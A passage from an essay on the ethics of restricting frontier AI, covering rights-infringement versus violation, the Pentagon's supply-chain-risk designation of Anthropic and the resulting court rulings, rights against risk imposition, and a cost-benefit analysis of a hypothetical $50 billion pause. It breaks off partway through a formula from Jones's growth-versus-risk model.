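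Gerald Gaus suggested that the hiker still owes the owner money because, during the storm, the owner's right becomes a right that nobody uses the cabin *without paying for it*. Frederick (2013), in *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3*, replies that a hiker who pays would then have infringed no right, even though she owes the money precisely because she infringed one. This reply is not decisive, because hotel guests owe money for their rooms without infringing any right. But the hiker also seems to owe the owner an explanation, and perhaps an apology, which favours Frederick because hotel guests owe neither.

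For developers, the dispute matters mostly after a restriction has ended. Both sides agree that the hiker may break in and a burglar may not, so they can also agree on which restrictions are violations. They may disagree about whether a government that justifiably shut down a model owes the developer anything as a matter of right.

### One loss, six causes

Suppose that a developer loses exactly $1 billion, and that only the cause of the loss changes.

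| Cause of the loss | Does it infringe a right? | Is it a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a better model | No, because nobody owed the developer its customers | No |
| A general safety rule, based on good evidence, delays all large models | Rawls would say no, and Nozick would say no if the models would violate other people's rights | No, if the danger is great enough |
| An order stops one firm's model | Yes, if other firms' models are just as dangerous and stay on sale | Yes, unless officials have a good reason for the difference |
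| Officials punish the firm for criticising them | Yes, its freedom of speech | Yes |
| Officials seize the model's weights | Yes, if the firm lawfully owns them | Only if the justification falls short |
| Officials stop the model without any evidence of danger | Yes, its right against arbitrary treatment | Yes |

The developer loses the same amount of money in every row, so any moral difference between the rows must lie in what people did to the developer and why.

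A modest right against arbitrary treatment entitles developers to a chance to respond and to a decision that has a legitimate aim and rests on evidence. A right to the best decision would be too strong, because every mistaken regulation would violate it. If officials respect the modest right but weigh the costs slightly wrongly, they cause a needless loss, which is a good reason to change the rule, but they don't violate anyone's rights. The modest right also explains how a developer with no right to sell a model could still have a complaint about how officials stopped the sale.

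### Why size alone is never enough

The comparison supports a general argument.

1. A loss is a violation only if somebody caused it by acting against a right.
2. To act against a right is to do something that one had a duty to the right-holder not to do.
3. A loss of any size can come about without anybody breaching such a duty, because a rival with a better product can cause it.
4. If size alone made a loss a violation, every loss of that size would be one, whatever its cause.
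5. Therefore, size alone never makes a loss a violation.

The first two premises only explain what the words mean, and the fourth explains the word "alone", so the premise about rivals is the one to dispute. The natural objection is that some losses are large enough to destroy a company. A founder with one product may lose everything in a six-month pause, and it seems callous to tell her that she has merely suffered an unusually big setback.

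But rivals destroy whole companies too, and a founder whose customers all leave for a better product has no complaint against the rival. A critic could accept this and make a better objection, that total loss matters when a *government* causes it. Shelly Kagan warned in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) that a factor that makes no moral difference in one setting may make a large difference in another, so the size of a loss could be decisive between a state and a citizen even if it is irrelevant between competitors.

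A government does not necessarily violate a company's rights by causing it to lose everything. Suppose a company's only product is a heart drug that turns out to kill patients, so the regulator withdraws it and the company closes. This does not violate the company's rights, because it had no right to keep selling a lethal drug.

Despite Kagan's warning, the size of a loss can still matter in combination with other factors. If a developer has a right, a larger loss needs a stronger justification. A ruinous order also raises the question of whether a milder one would have worked, and if officials never considered one, most of the loss may have been unnecessary. A rule that forbids every use of a thing leaves its owner with little more than nominal ownership, which may be why American courts have a special rule for the total loss of land's value.

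### Seizures, lone orders and missing evidence

Seizure is better evidence of an infringement than of a violation. The hiker who burns the owner's furniture takes it completely but does nothing wrong. A government could likewise be justified in seizing a model's weights if the developer could not keep criminals from getting them. Officials can also violate a company's rights without taking any of its property, for example by banning its product because its chief executive insulted a minister.

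Because model weights are easy to copy, an agency could take a copy and leave the developer with the original. The developer could still run the model but would no longer be the only one able to. Unlike a shutdown, seizure also lets the government use the model. Officials who only want to prevent harm can usually lock or delete the weights. If they insist on a working copy, they need an additional reason, and without one it is fair to suspect that they were more interested in having the model than in preventing harm.

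An order aimed at a single firm raises a similar suspicion, though a regulator who finds one contaminated batch of medicine rightly recalls only that batch. The order's fairness depends on whether the firms that officials left alone were relevantly different. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether there was such a difference in the June suspension of Fable 5. If officials cannot name a relevant difference, the firm they singled out can fairly complain, even if the same restriction would have been acceptable as a rule for every firm.

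Evidence is a separate matter, because officials can impose a needed restriction by luck. If they stop a model on a hunch and researchers later find that it would have caused a disaster, the officials did some good, but when they acted they had no more justification than a burglar who happens to steal a faulty heater. If the hiker breaks into the cabin after hearing a reliable forecast of a deadly storm, breaking in is reasonable even if the storm turns away, though the hiker still owes the owner for the broken window. Both cases suggest judging officials by what they knew, or could easily have found out, when they acted. A well-founded precaution does not become a rights violation just because the danger never arrives.

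### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest test so far of whether a bad motive can turn a commercial loss into a rights violation. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

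On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March.

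Officials objected to limits that Anthropic itself had set for safety reasons, and they said they feared the model might fail them in a military operation. They did not argue that Claude was too dangerous for the public to use. The case is therefore good evidence about motive and procedure, but poor evidence about when a state may stop a dangerous model.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Under the test she applied, a company must show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, and the government must then prove that it would have done the same anyway. Lin relied heavily on the officials' words. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The only analysis behind the designation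 was a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

She also found that officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while the same two limits were in place. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The measures also reached far beyond any military risk, to agencies with no role in national security and private business unrelated to defence.

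The appeals court in Washington reviewed the designation under the other law and upheld it 2-1 on 25 September. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning about speech. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion hurt the company, but found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025. Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and the department kept negotiating. The department acted only after Anthropic had finally refused the contract term.

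Katsas's timeline shows convincingly that Anthropic's general advocacy did not provoke the designation. It less clearly separates the effect of the refusal from the effect of its publicity, because Amodei refused in a public statement. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas because it tied the threat to the contract term two days before that statement. Lin answered that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the press was already covering the dispute. She added that the government's own lawyers now said they feared tampering whatever the contract allowed, which implies that agreeing to the term would not have prevented the designation.

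The two judges may both be largely right, because they were judging somewhat different acts. Wanting a more compliant supplier can explain why the department dropped Claude from its own systems, but it doesn't explain well why unrelated agencies and private companies were ordered to cut their ties. That order looks much more like punishment.

The two courts also applied different laws. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law before Lin concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the law before the appeals court covers any person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation in this sense. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as having no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but its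 intentions made no difference under that law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her view that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. She therefore did not need to decide whether the government had retaliated.

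The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin found that officials had given Anthropic no warning of the measures and no chance to answer the case against it, and had shown no urgency that could excuse this. A hearing might have mattered, because Michael's memo rested mainly on the fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that the department tests every new version first.

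The appeals court thought it sufficient that the department promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and let the company contest it afterwards. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's petition, the majority also treated procedural shortfalls as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed the decision. This is doubtful as a general principle, because officials who learn before they act that their main fear is mistaken may choose a milder measure, and it is hard to know afterwards whether they would have. In this case, the government did abandon its claim about altering Claude after installation, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes, though the court found Anthropic's control over training and future updates enough to uphold the designation.

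None of this depended on the amount of money at stake. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In April, when the appeals court refused to suspend the designation during the case, it described the risk as a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. If it had quietly given all its AI work to OpenAI, Anthropic could have lost all its defence revenue and had no grounds for a legal complaint. In her view, the company did not need to show a right to any particular contract, because it had a right to be considered for government work like everyone else, and officials had taken that away while branding it a danger to the country.

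Lin's permanent injunction against the broader measures remains in force, as does the designation keeping Claude out of defence contract work, which the appeals court upheld. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### When nobody pays

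The cabin and dock cases both ended in a debt, but failing to pay such a debt does not turn a justified act into a violation. A hiker who has no money and never will may still break into the cabin to avoid freezing to death. It would be strange to tell her to stay outside in a storm that a rich hiker may escape. If a hiker could pay and refuses, the refusal is a separate wrong, and the break-in remains justified. In the same way, a government that rightly stops a model and then withholds money it owes violates the developer's right to be paid, but this does not make the original order a violation.

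On Gaus's version of the right, by contrast, nobody may use the cabin without paying, so a hiker who never pays violates the right by using the cabin. Likewise, a government that orders a shutdown while planning not to compensate the developer violates the developer's right as soon as it gives the order. But refusing to pay matters only if the developer is owed compensation, and some losses don't call for any. For example, nobody thinks a company with a better model must compensate its rivals for the customers it wins from them.

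*Vincent* is also a weaker precedent for developers than it first appears. The Minnesota judges noted that nothing belonging to the dock's owners had threatened anybody. The dock was simply useful to a ship in trouble. A dangerous AI model is more like a burning house that the neighbours have to pull down before the fire spreads. *Violation of Property Rights* (2007), a survey in the North Dakota Law Review, groups fires, floods, infectious disease and a mad dog under "public necessity", the doctrine that lets people destroy property to protect the community. Killing a mad dog deprives its owner of property, but it is hard to see why the people it threatened should compensate him.

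The dock is a better comparison for a developer whose work is safe. Suppose a dangerous system is spreading across the internet, and the government takes over a company's data centre for a month to fight it. The company did nothing to create the danger and the public benefits, so the case for paying the company is as strong as the dock owners' was. Most safety restrictions fall between the dog and the dock, because officials usually have to act before anyone knows whether the model would have hurt people. If it later proves harmless, its developer has borne a cost to protect everyone else, and has a better claim to have the public share that cost than a developer whose model really was dangerous.

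## Do people exposed to AI risk have rights against developers?

When a government restricts AI, both developers and the people a dangerous model might hurt have rights at stake. The rights of the people at risk may leave the developer with no right for the government to override.

1. People have a right that others not expose them to serious risk without their consent.
2. Some AI development exposes people to such a risk.
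3. Nobody has a right to violate other people's rights.
4. Therefore, a government that stops this development takes nothing that the developer was entitled to.

If the argument is sound, the government doesn't have to show that it is preventing enough harm to override the developer's right to carry on, because the developer had no such right. The third premise is hard to deny. People have a right to do some wrong things, such as dropping a friend out of spite, but dropping a friend doesn't violate anyone's rights.

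However, exposing people to a risk might infringe their rights without violating them, as the hiker's break-in at the cabin did. The first premise therefore needs an account of which risks people may impose on others without asking, and philosophers have found it very hard to give one.

### Can a risk wrong someone it never harms?

In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) imagines a man who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the sleeper never finds out. Nobody is hurt or frightened, but the man certainly seems to have infringed the sleeper's rights. He could not justify what he did by how much he enjoyed it, a bystander would have been entitled to use force to stop him, and a court could rightly punish him.

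The legal philosopher Stephen Perry denies that a risk is itself a harm. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, explains Perry's reasoning with a workplace toxin that makes a quarter of the exposed men ill. Each man either has the bodily features that lead to the illness or lacks them. The 25 per cent figure describes the group and reflects how little anyone knows about each man. Perry still thinks that risks can infringe rights, because people's interest in not being harmed is important enough to give them a second interest, in having the first one secure.

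John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, bases the right on autonomy. Imposing a risk on people takes safe options away from them. A trap hidden on a path, for example, leaves walkers with one fewer safe route even if nobody steps on it. This argument fits the worst AI risks fairly well, since a catastrophe that would reach everyone leaves nobody a safe place to go. Oberdiek doesn't conclude that every risk is wrong. According to a review of his book in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he sets the permissible level of risk by contractarian principles, which are based on terms the people affected could agree on.

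### Why a right against every risk would forbid driving

If people had an absolute right against all risk, nobody would be allowed to use a toaster, because it might start a fire that kills a neighbour. Nobody would be allowed to drive through a town without the permission of everyone in it. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Such a right would rule out spam filters as well as the most powerful AI models.

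One remedy is to give people a right only against risks above a certain probability, but Nozick could not find a principled place to set the cut-off. He considered a version in which an act violates someone's rights if its expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, reaches a fixed value. But believers in natural rights hold that stealing even a penny violates a right. A value low enough to prohibit that theft would also prohibit many ordinary activities that carry small risks, while a higher value would permit small thefts.

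Cut-offs also give strange results. Suppose the cut-off is one in 500,000. A man who picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, can pull the trigger on a sleeping person without infringing any right. In another of Smith's cases, someone has to get rid of a toxic chemical. Dumping it in a pond gives one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of poisoning, while dumping it in a river gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. A cut-off between those two figures forbids using the pond and allows using the river, although dumping the chemical in the river has about a 63 per cent chance of poisoning somebody.

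Risks also add up over time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of human extinction from continued AI development. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Nozick noticed the same problem with ordinary dangers. Banning every small risk would be too strict when only the total is intolerable, but someone must then decide which risks to allow, and he saw no way to do this without a central authority. This is a good reason to have a regulator that limits the total risk from all developers, since no developer can do that alone.

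McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts that every risk infringes a right, with no cut-off for small ones. Some risks are still permissible, because rights are not absolute and a small benefit can justify a tiny infringement. McCarthy measures the burden on the person at risk by multiplying harm by probability, so a 10 per cent chance of a ten-unit harm counts as one unit. A greater burden requires a greater benefit. The pleasure of a Sunday drive can justify the slight danger to people living by the road, but in normal circumstances no benefit could justify exposing someone to intense radiation.

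McCarthy took the idea of trading benefits against burdens from Judith Jarvis Thomson, but Thomson argued against a right of this kind. On his reading, she thought a theory of rights doesn't have to explain what is wrong with imposing risks. If she was right, the first premise fails. People would still have a right that developers not kill them, and risking their lives could still be wrong, but it wouldn't infringe a separate right.

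Smith objects that McCarthy makes rights too weak, because a right means little if somebody's wish for toast can outweigh it. McCarthy also has trouble explaining why playing Russian roulette on someone with a million-chamber gun is worse than an equally dangerous drive. He suggests that the shooter intends to impose the risk and the driver doesn't. But suppose a man's toaster is broken, and a stranger offers him toast if he fires the gun at a sleeper. If he fires, he intends only to get the toast, but his act is hardly any better than the original shooter's.

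Smith's own solution distinguishes how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. If a working toaster burns down a building, something must have gone wrong that needs explaining. If the revolver fires, nothing has gone wrong with it, because the bullet was as likely to be in that chamber as in any other. A disaster caused by an advanced AI model might be more like the revolver firing than the toaster starting a fire. Developers train models through a process they only partly understand, and Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. If a model did something terrible that its tests had not ruled out, it would be hard to call that abnormal.

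Steigleder holds that people have a right against risks imposed without sufficient reason, but also a right to act, which a ban on all risks would restrict too much. He therefore generally permits a risk if the harm would be moderate and temporary, if the person acting can and will pay for nearly all of it, or if that person can control the danger, as a careful driver can. He forbids other risks, and any risk of mass catastrophe even if it seems controllable, unless there is a special justification such as consent. His categories have vague boundaries, but they explain why a driver and a man with a revolver differ even when the odds of harm are the same.

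These theories support different versions of the first premise. On McCarthy's view, almost every AI release infringes billions of people's rights, but usually so slightly that a modest benefit justifies the release. Anyone making the argument must therefore still weigh benefits against risks. Steigleder's version is narrower but more useful to a regulator, because a developer who imposes an uncontrolled, lethal risk needs a special reason to do so.

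### Fair exchange and consent

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, also starts from a right against risk and asks when it can be overridden. He rejects a rule that every risk must benefit the person exposed to it, because other people's driving puts us at risk without benefiting us. People could instead exchange the same risk, so that I may drive near you if you may drive near me. That rule would permit the risks of traffic but not those of factories, since people who live near different factories face different dangers and buy different products. Hansson therefore requires that the whole social system of risk-taking work to each person's advantage. Because this would still allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and ends up barely better off than it would be outside society, he adds that the system must be equitable, giving everyone a fair share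 of the advantages.

Frontier AI doesn't fit this pattern of exchange well. Drivers give others the same freedom to drive, but hardly anyone outside a few companies can train a frontier model. Other people can still complain about the risk even though developers would also die in a global catastrophe, just as passengers can complain about a taxi driver who speeds even though he risks his own life too.

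A developer could answer that people at risk also stand to gain from new medicines and protection against other disasters. Aaronson defends his 2 per cent in roughly this way, arguing that AI might save humanity from other threats. This kind of argument can meet Hansson's test because the benefit goes to the people exposed, but it has to hold for each of them. A terminally ill person might gain from a hurried gamble on a cure that would be a terrible bet for a healthy child, and under Hansson's rule the patient's gain can't offset the child's loss.

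Consent would resolve the question of rights if developers could get it, but requiring it from everyone would give each of eight billion people a veto. If the same rule covered cars and coal fires, we could all stop one another from using them. Häggström accepts that individual informed consent, as used in medicine, is unsuitable for technologies that affect everybody. He asks instead for democratic consent, which would require elections fought largely over AI risk and voters who understood it, and in August 2025 he thought neither existed.

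However, a majority vote doesn't mean that everyone put at risk has consented. A town can't hold a referendum to authorise a man to play Russian roulette on one of its residents. A democracy can set a fair limit on risk when citizens reasonably disagree about it, and give those who object a chance to change the law later. This works less well across borders. American voters can decide which risks to accept for themselves, but Brazilians and Kenyans who would die in the same catastrophe have no vote in American elections. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its argument that states have an international obligation to regulate AI on the human right to life, which foreigners have as much as citizens do.

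If no law limits the risk from an AI system, the developer sets the limit. Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask, for any AI system, who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. They apply the idea of domination from republican political theory to decisions that harm people who had no say in them. A company's board decides and its shareholders benefit, while most of the people exposed do neither. A national law is an imperfect remedy, but it gives at least some of them a say.

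### Can a developer pay for the risk?

Compensation is a common compromise for activities that are both dangerous and useful. Endörfer argues that banning highly beneficial activities outright would be extremely costly and intuitively implausible, and that requiring compensation for the harm they cause can help settle the conflict. Nozick considers two forms of compensation, in which the person who creates the risk pays either only the people who are harmed or everyone who is exposed.

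Nozick thinks some acts should be prohibited even if the victims would be compensated. If a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will probably spend the month in fear, even if $2,000 would fully make up for the injury. Other people will also worry that they may be next, and nobody will pay them for that. He thinks this fear is a good reason to prohibit assault. By contrast, few people would spend a month afraid that somebody might borrow their car and pay for it.

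Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds serious practical problems with probability thresholds and with a duty to compensate for every infringement. Compensation is much harder to carry out when the victim dies. Nozick suggests that a risk-taker could owe money to the victim's estate, and that people could sell the right to this payment while alive. Someone with a small chance of dying in an accident would then get a little money now, and the buyer would collect if the accident happened.

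Compensating people afterwards might work for a factory explosion, but it can't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Nobody would therefore have a reason to buy the right to compensation beforehand. The developer would have to pay everyone in advance for exposure to the risk. Suppose people wanted $100 each to accept a one-in-100,000 chance of death. Paying eight billion people would cost $800 billion, and at the same rate a 1 per cent risk would cost $800 trillion. Even then, paying people wouldn't show that they had agreed to the risk.

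A cut-off can still apply to a risk of extinction, because a regulator can enforce it before anyone dies. Fair exchange and democratic consent can also apply if people receive the benefits and vote before developers take the risk. Compensation after the event, which courts know best how to enforce, is the only proposal that fails completely for extinction.

### What Nozick would pay a developer

If a government stops a risky activity, it may owe something to the person it stops. Nozick gives the example of an epileptic who is forbidden to drive because he might have a seizure. He might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and in a society built around cars the ban puts him at a serious disadvantage. Nozick's principle of compensation requires those who gain safety from such a ban to make up for that disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis.

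Some people think it is incoherent to forbid the driving and also pay compensation, because if we have a right to forbid it, we owe nothing, and if we don't, we should stop forbidding it. Nozick replies that we may have a right to forbid it only if we pay.

Nozick doesn't think everyone who is stopped from imposing a risk is owed compensation. You owe nothing to someone you stop from playing Russian roulette on you. A manufacturer barred from using an efficient but very dangerous process is owed nothing either, even though protecting the neighbours costs him money. Nozick first tries to distinguish these cases from a ban on driving by saying that nearly everybody drives and hardly anybody uses the dangerous process. But this depends on how one describes the activity, since the manufacturer is also "earning a living". He therefore asks whether the ban leaves someone disadvantaged compared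 with the normal situation. A manufacturer who loses his most profitable option but has other profitable ones is not disadvantaged in this sense.

Most frontier developers are in the manufacturer's position. A company that has to pause its largest training run can still sell its existing models, and under Nozick's principle it is owed nothing for the profit it would have made from the new one. A founder might have a better claim if the ban took away her only way to earn a living, but Nozick calls that an extravagant supposition, and an AI founder can usually find other work.

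Nozick also limits what people can charge for not endangering others. Paying a gangster to leave you alone makes you no better off than if he had never existed. When people are owed compensation for giving up a dangerous activity, they are owed only enough to cover the disadvantage the ban causes them. A developer therefore couldn't demand a share of what humanity would pay to avoid extinction.

Nozick reaches this conclusion even though he strongly defends property rights. It applies only to activities dangerous enough to prohibit, and he never says exactly how dangerous an activity must be.

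### Cyberattacks, misuse and billions of lives

Suppose a new model has one chance in a thousand of helping criminals steal $200 million they couldn't have stolen otherwise. The expected loss is $200,000. The developer monitors for misuse and carries enough insurance to repay the victims in full. On Steigleder's account, the developer may generally take this risk, because the harm normally won't happen and the victims would get their money back if it did. The first premise therefore doesn't apply, and a government would need another justification for banning the model.

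If the attack could also shut down a hospital, insurance is no longer enough, because money can't compensate a patient who dies. The developer then has to keep the danger under control. June's dispute between officials and Anthropic over Fable 5 was about much the same issue.

If someone uses an otherwise harmless model to help make a deadly virus, the user commits the most direct wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a view on which a person who merely enables someone else to kill does not cause the death. On that view, a driver isn't absolutely forbidden to take terrorists to the place where they will shoot a policeman if the driver's family will otherwise be killed. But the driver still needs a very good reason, and being paid for the ride isn't good enough.

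The developer's responsibility depends heavily on what it knows and can prevent. If it could easily block requests for help with viruses but doesn't, it is itself imposing a risk. If it takes every reasonable precaution and a determined criminal gets through, the victims' complaint is mainly against the criminal. A government might still be right to withdraw the model, but it would be restricting a developer who violates nobody's rights in order to stop someone else from violating them, and it would have to override whatever right the developer has. Publishing a model's weights weakens the developer's position, because the developer can't later add safeguards to copies that other people control.

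The argument is strongest when a model might kill billions. Häggström compares the developer to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car, though the driver, unlike the developer, asks the passengers first. He calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but he doesn't want to rest the whole case on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms.

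The probability of harm from AI is disputed, but people don't need an exact probability to object to the risk. They need more certainty when the stakes are higher, as Hansson's example shows. Suppose you have carefully checked a revolver and would say you know it is empty. If somebody then points it at your head and asks to pull the trigger, it is reasonable to refuse. A developer would therefore be wrong to say that nobody can have a right against a danger that nobody can measure.

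Häggström concludes that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. Taken literally, this could again block all new technology, since nobody can prove that any of it is perfectly safe. It seems fairer to ask critics first for credible evidence of a realistic danger, and then to expect the developer to answer it. The danger can also arise before release, during training and testing, because testers have to run a model before they know whether it is safe.

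If there is such evidence, Steigleder's ordinary excuses don't apply, because the developer can't compensate for the harm, can't show that it controls the model and hasn't obtained anybody's consent. It could still argue that AI will prevent greater dangers, but Steigleder accepts that justification only if those dangers can't be prevented without taking risks. To resist a six-month pause on these grounds, a developer would have to show that the delay was more dangerous than going ahead. Otherwise, the pause doesn't violate the developer's rights. Officials would still owe it a hearing, and they would need a separate reason to seize the model's weights.

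### Would a rival do it anyway?

Developers sometimes say that stopping is pointless because somebody else will build the same model. Häggström finds this attitude in a 2019 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "technology happens because it is possible". He replies that explaining why companies behave like this doesn't excuse it.

Some moral theories treat a harm differently if it was about to happen anyway. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a climber is falling to his death and dragging his rescuer down with him. The rescuer may cut the rope, because this only hastens a death that was already coming. But the rescuer knows that the climber will die either way, and cutting the rope is the rescuer's only way to survive. A developer does not know that its rival will succeed or that governments will fail to stop that rival.

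People exposed to a risk still have a complaint against the developer even if a rival would have imposed the same risk. A burglar wrongs a homeowner even if another burglar would have robbed the house an hour later. Rivals matter more to what a restriction achieves. Stopping one company may hardly reduce the danger, and its customers would then lose a useful product for little gain in safety. That objection no longer applies if the restriction also covers the rivals, so a developer who sincerely believes that others would go ahead has a good reason to support a general rule.

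A developer might claim instead that it is safer than its rivals and that the world is better off if it builds advanced AI first. This would be a much better defence if it were true. A sober passenger may be justified in taking the wheel from a drunk driver. But the passenger replaces the driver, whereas a new AI company usually operates alongside its rivals. Suppose one company creates a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a more careful competitor adds an independent risk of 1 per cent. The total rises to almost 3 per cent. To reduce the danger, the newcomer has to displace the first company or make it more careful. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each added a competitor to the race. According to Häggström, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI.

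## Where do welfare-based accounts draw the line?

On the simplest welfare-based account, a restriction is right if it is expected to do more good than harm, with a developer's losses counting exactly as much as anyone else's. Even a pause expected to do only slightly more good than harm is therefore the right choice. This makes it important to estimate the harm accurately, and a developer's financial records are a poor guide to the total losses a restriction causes across society.

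### Which losses count?

Suppose a subscriber pays $100 a month for a model that is worth $200 to her and costs the developer $40 to run. Officials shut it down, and she switches to a rival's model with the same price and running cost, which is worth only $170 to her. The developer loses $60 of profit, but the rival gains the same amount, which economists call a transfer. The net loss is $30, the difference between what the two models are worth to her.

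If there is no rival, the developer still loses $60, and the subscriber loses the full $100 by which she valued the model above its price. The real loss is then $160, which is more than the developer's lost revenue. Society therefore tends to lose less than the company does from an order against one company, but it can lose more than the companies do from an industry-wide pause. In rights-based accounts, the order against one company is usually the greater concern.

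A fall in a developer's share price mostly reflects the profits it expects to lose, so adding the two together counts the same loss twice. Money already spent on training is gone whatever officials decide, so the loss from a shutdown is the model's future value. Sales that move to a foreign rival count as a loss for a government that cares only about its own citizens, but not in an impartial welfare account. Dollars are an imperfect measure of welfare, since losing $1,000 hurts a struggling founder more than a wealthy shareholder.

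The largest harm from a safety restriction may not appear in any company's accounts. If a restricted model would have helped researchers find a treatment six months sooner, some patients will die because of the delay, and no one will be able to identify them.

### A $50 billion pause

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a pause costs $50 billion after transfers cancel out and lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

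The pause lowers the chance of 10 million deaths by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. It prevents 10,000 deaths in expectation, although in reality it will prevent either none or 10 million.

To compare deaths with dollars, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This figure is not the amount anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. US agencies routinely use figures of about $10 million or more (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*).

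At that value, preventing 10,000 expected deaths is worth $100 billion, twice what the pause costs. The pause would break even if it cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points, half the reduction assumed here. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Cost | Benefit | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | $100 billion | 0.05 points |
| The pause is four times as expensive | $200 billion | $100 billion | 0.2 points |
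| The catastrophe would kill 1 million | $50 billion | $10 billion | 0.5 points |
| The catastrophe would kill 8 billion | $50 billion | $80 trillion | 0.00006 points |
| A statistical life is worth $2 million | $50 billion | $20 billion | 0.25 points |
| The pause delays treatments that would have saved 10,000 people | $150 billion | $100 billion | 0.15 points |

When the catastrophe is human extinction, the cost of the pause hardly matters. This helps explain why people who take extinction risk seriously seem unmoved by a developer's lost revenue. It also makes the result fragile, because a tiny, largely invented probability can justify nearly any expense.

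The lower value of life matters because a global catastrophe would kill many people who can't afford to pay much for safety. A calculation based on what people actually pay for safety would value an American's life far above a Kenyan's. This is hard to defend on a theory that counts everyone's welfare equally.

In the last row, a six-month delay to treatments that save 20,000 people a year causes as many deaths as the pause is expected to prevent, so the pause fails the test even without counting the $50 billion.

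The 0.1 points must also be an average over everything that could happen, including the ways a pause could backfire. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists more than a dozen of these. For example, work could move to less careful developers or into secret military projects, or chips could keep improving during the pause so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the pause cuts the risk by 0.1 points, a 20 per cent chance that it does nothing and a 20 per cent chance that it raises the risk by 0.1 points. The average cut is then only 0.04 points, worth $40 billion, which is less than the pause would cost.

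### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The example treats AI's benefits as a lump sum. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) instead asks how much extinction risk people should accept for the economic growth AI might bring.

In his first model, people decide how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a small chance of killing everyone. They should stop when another year's danger costs as much as another year's growth is worth, which happens when

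v = g / δ

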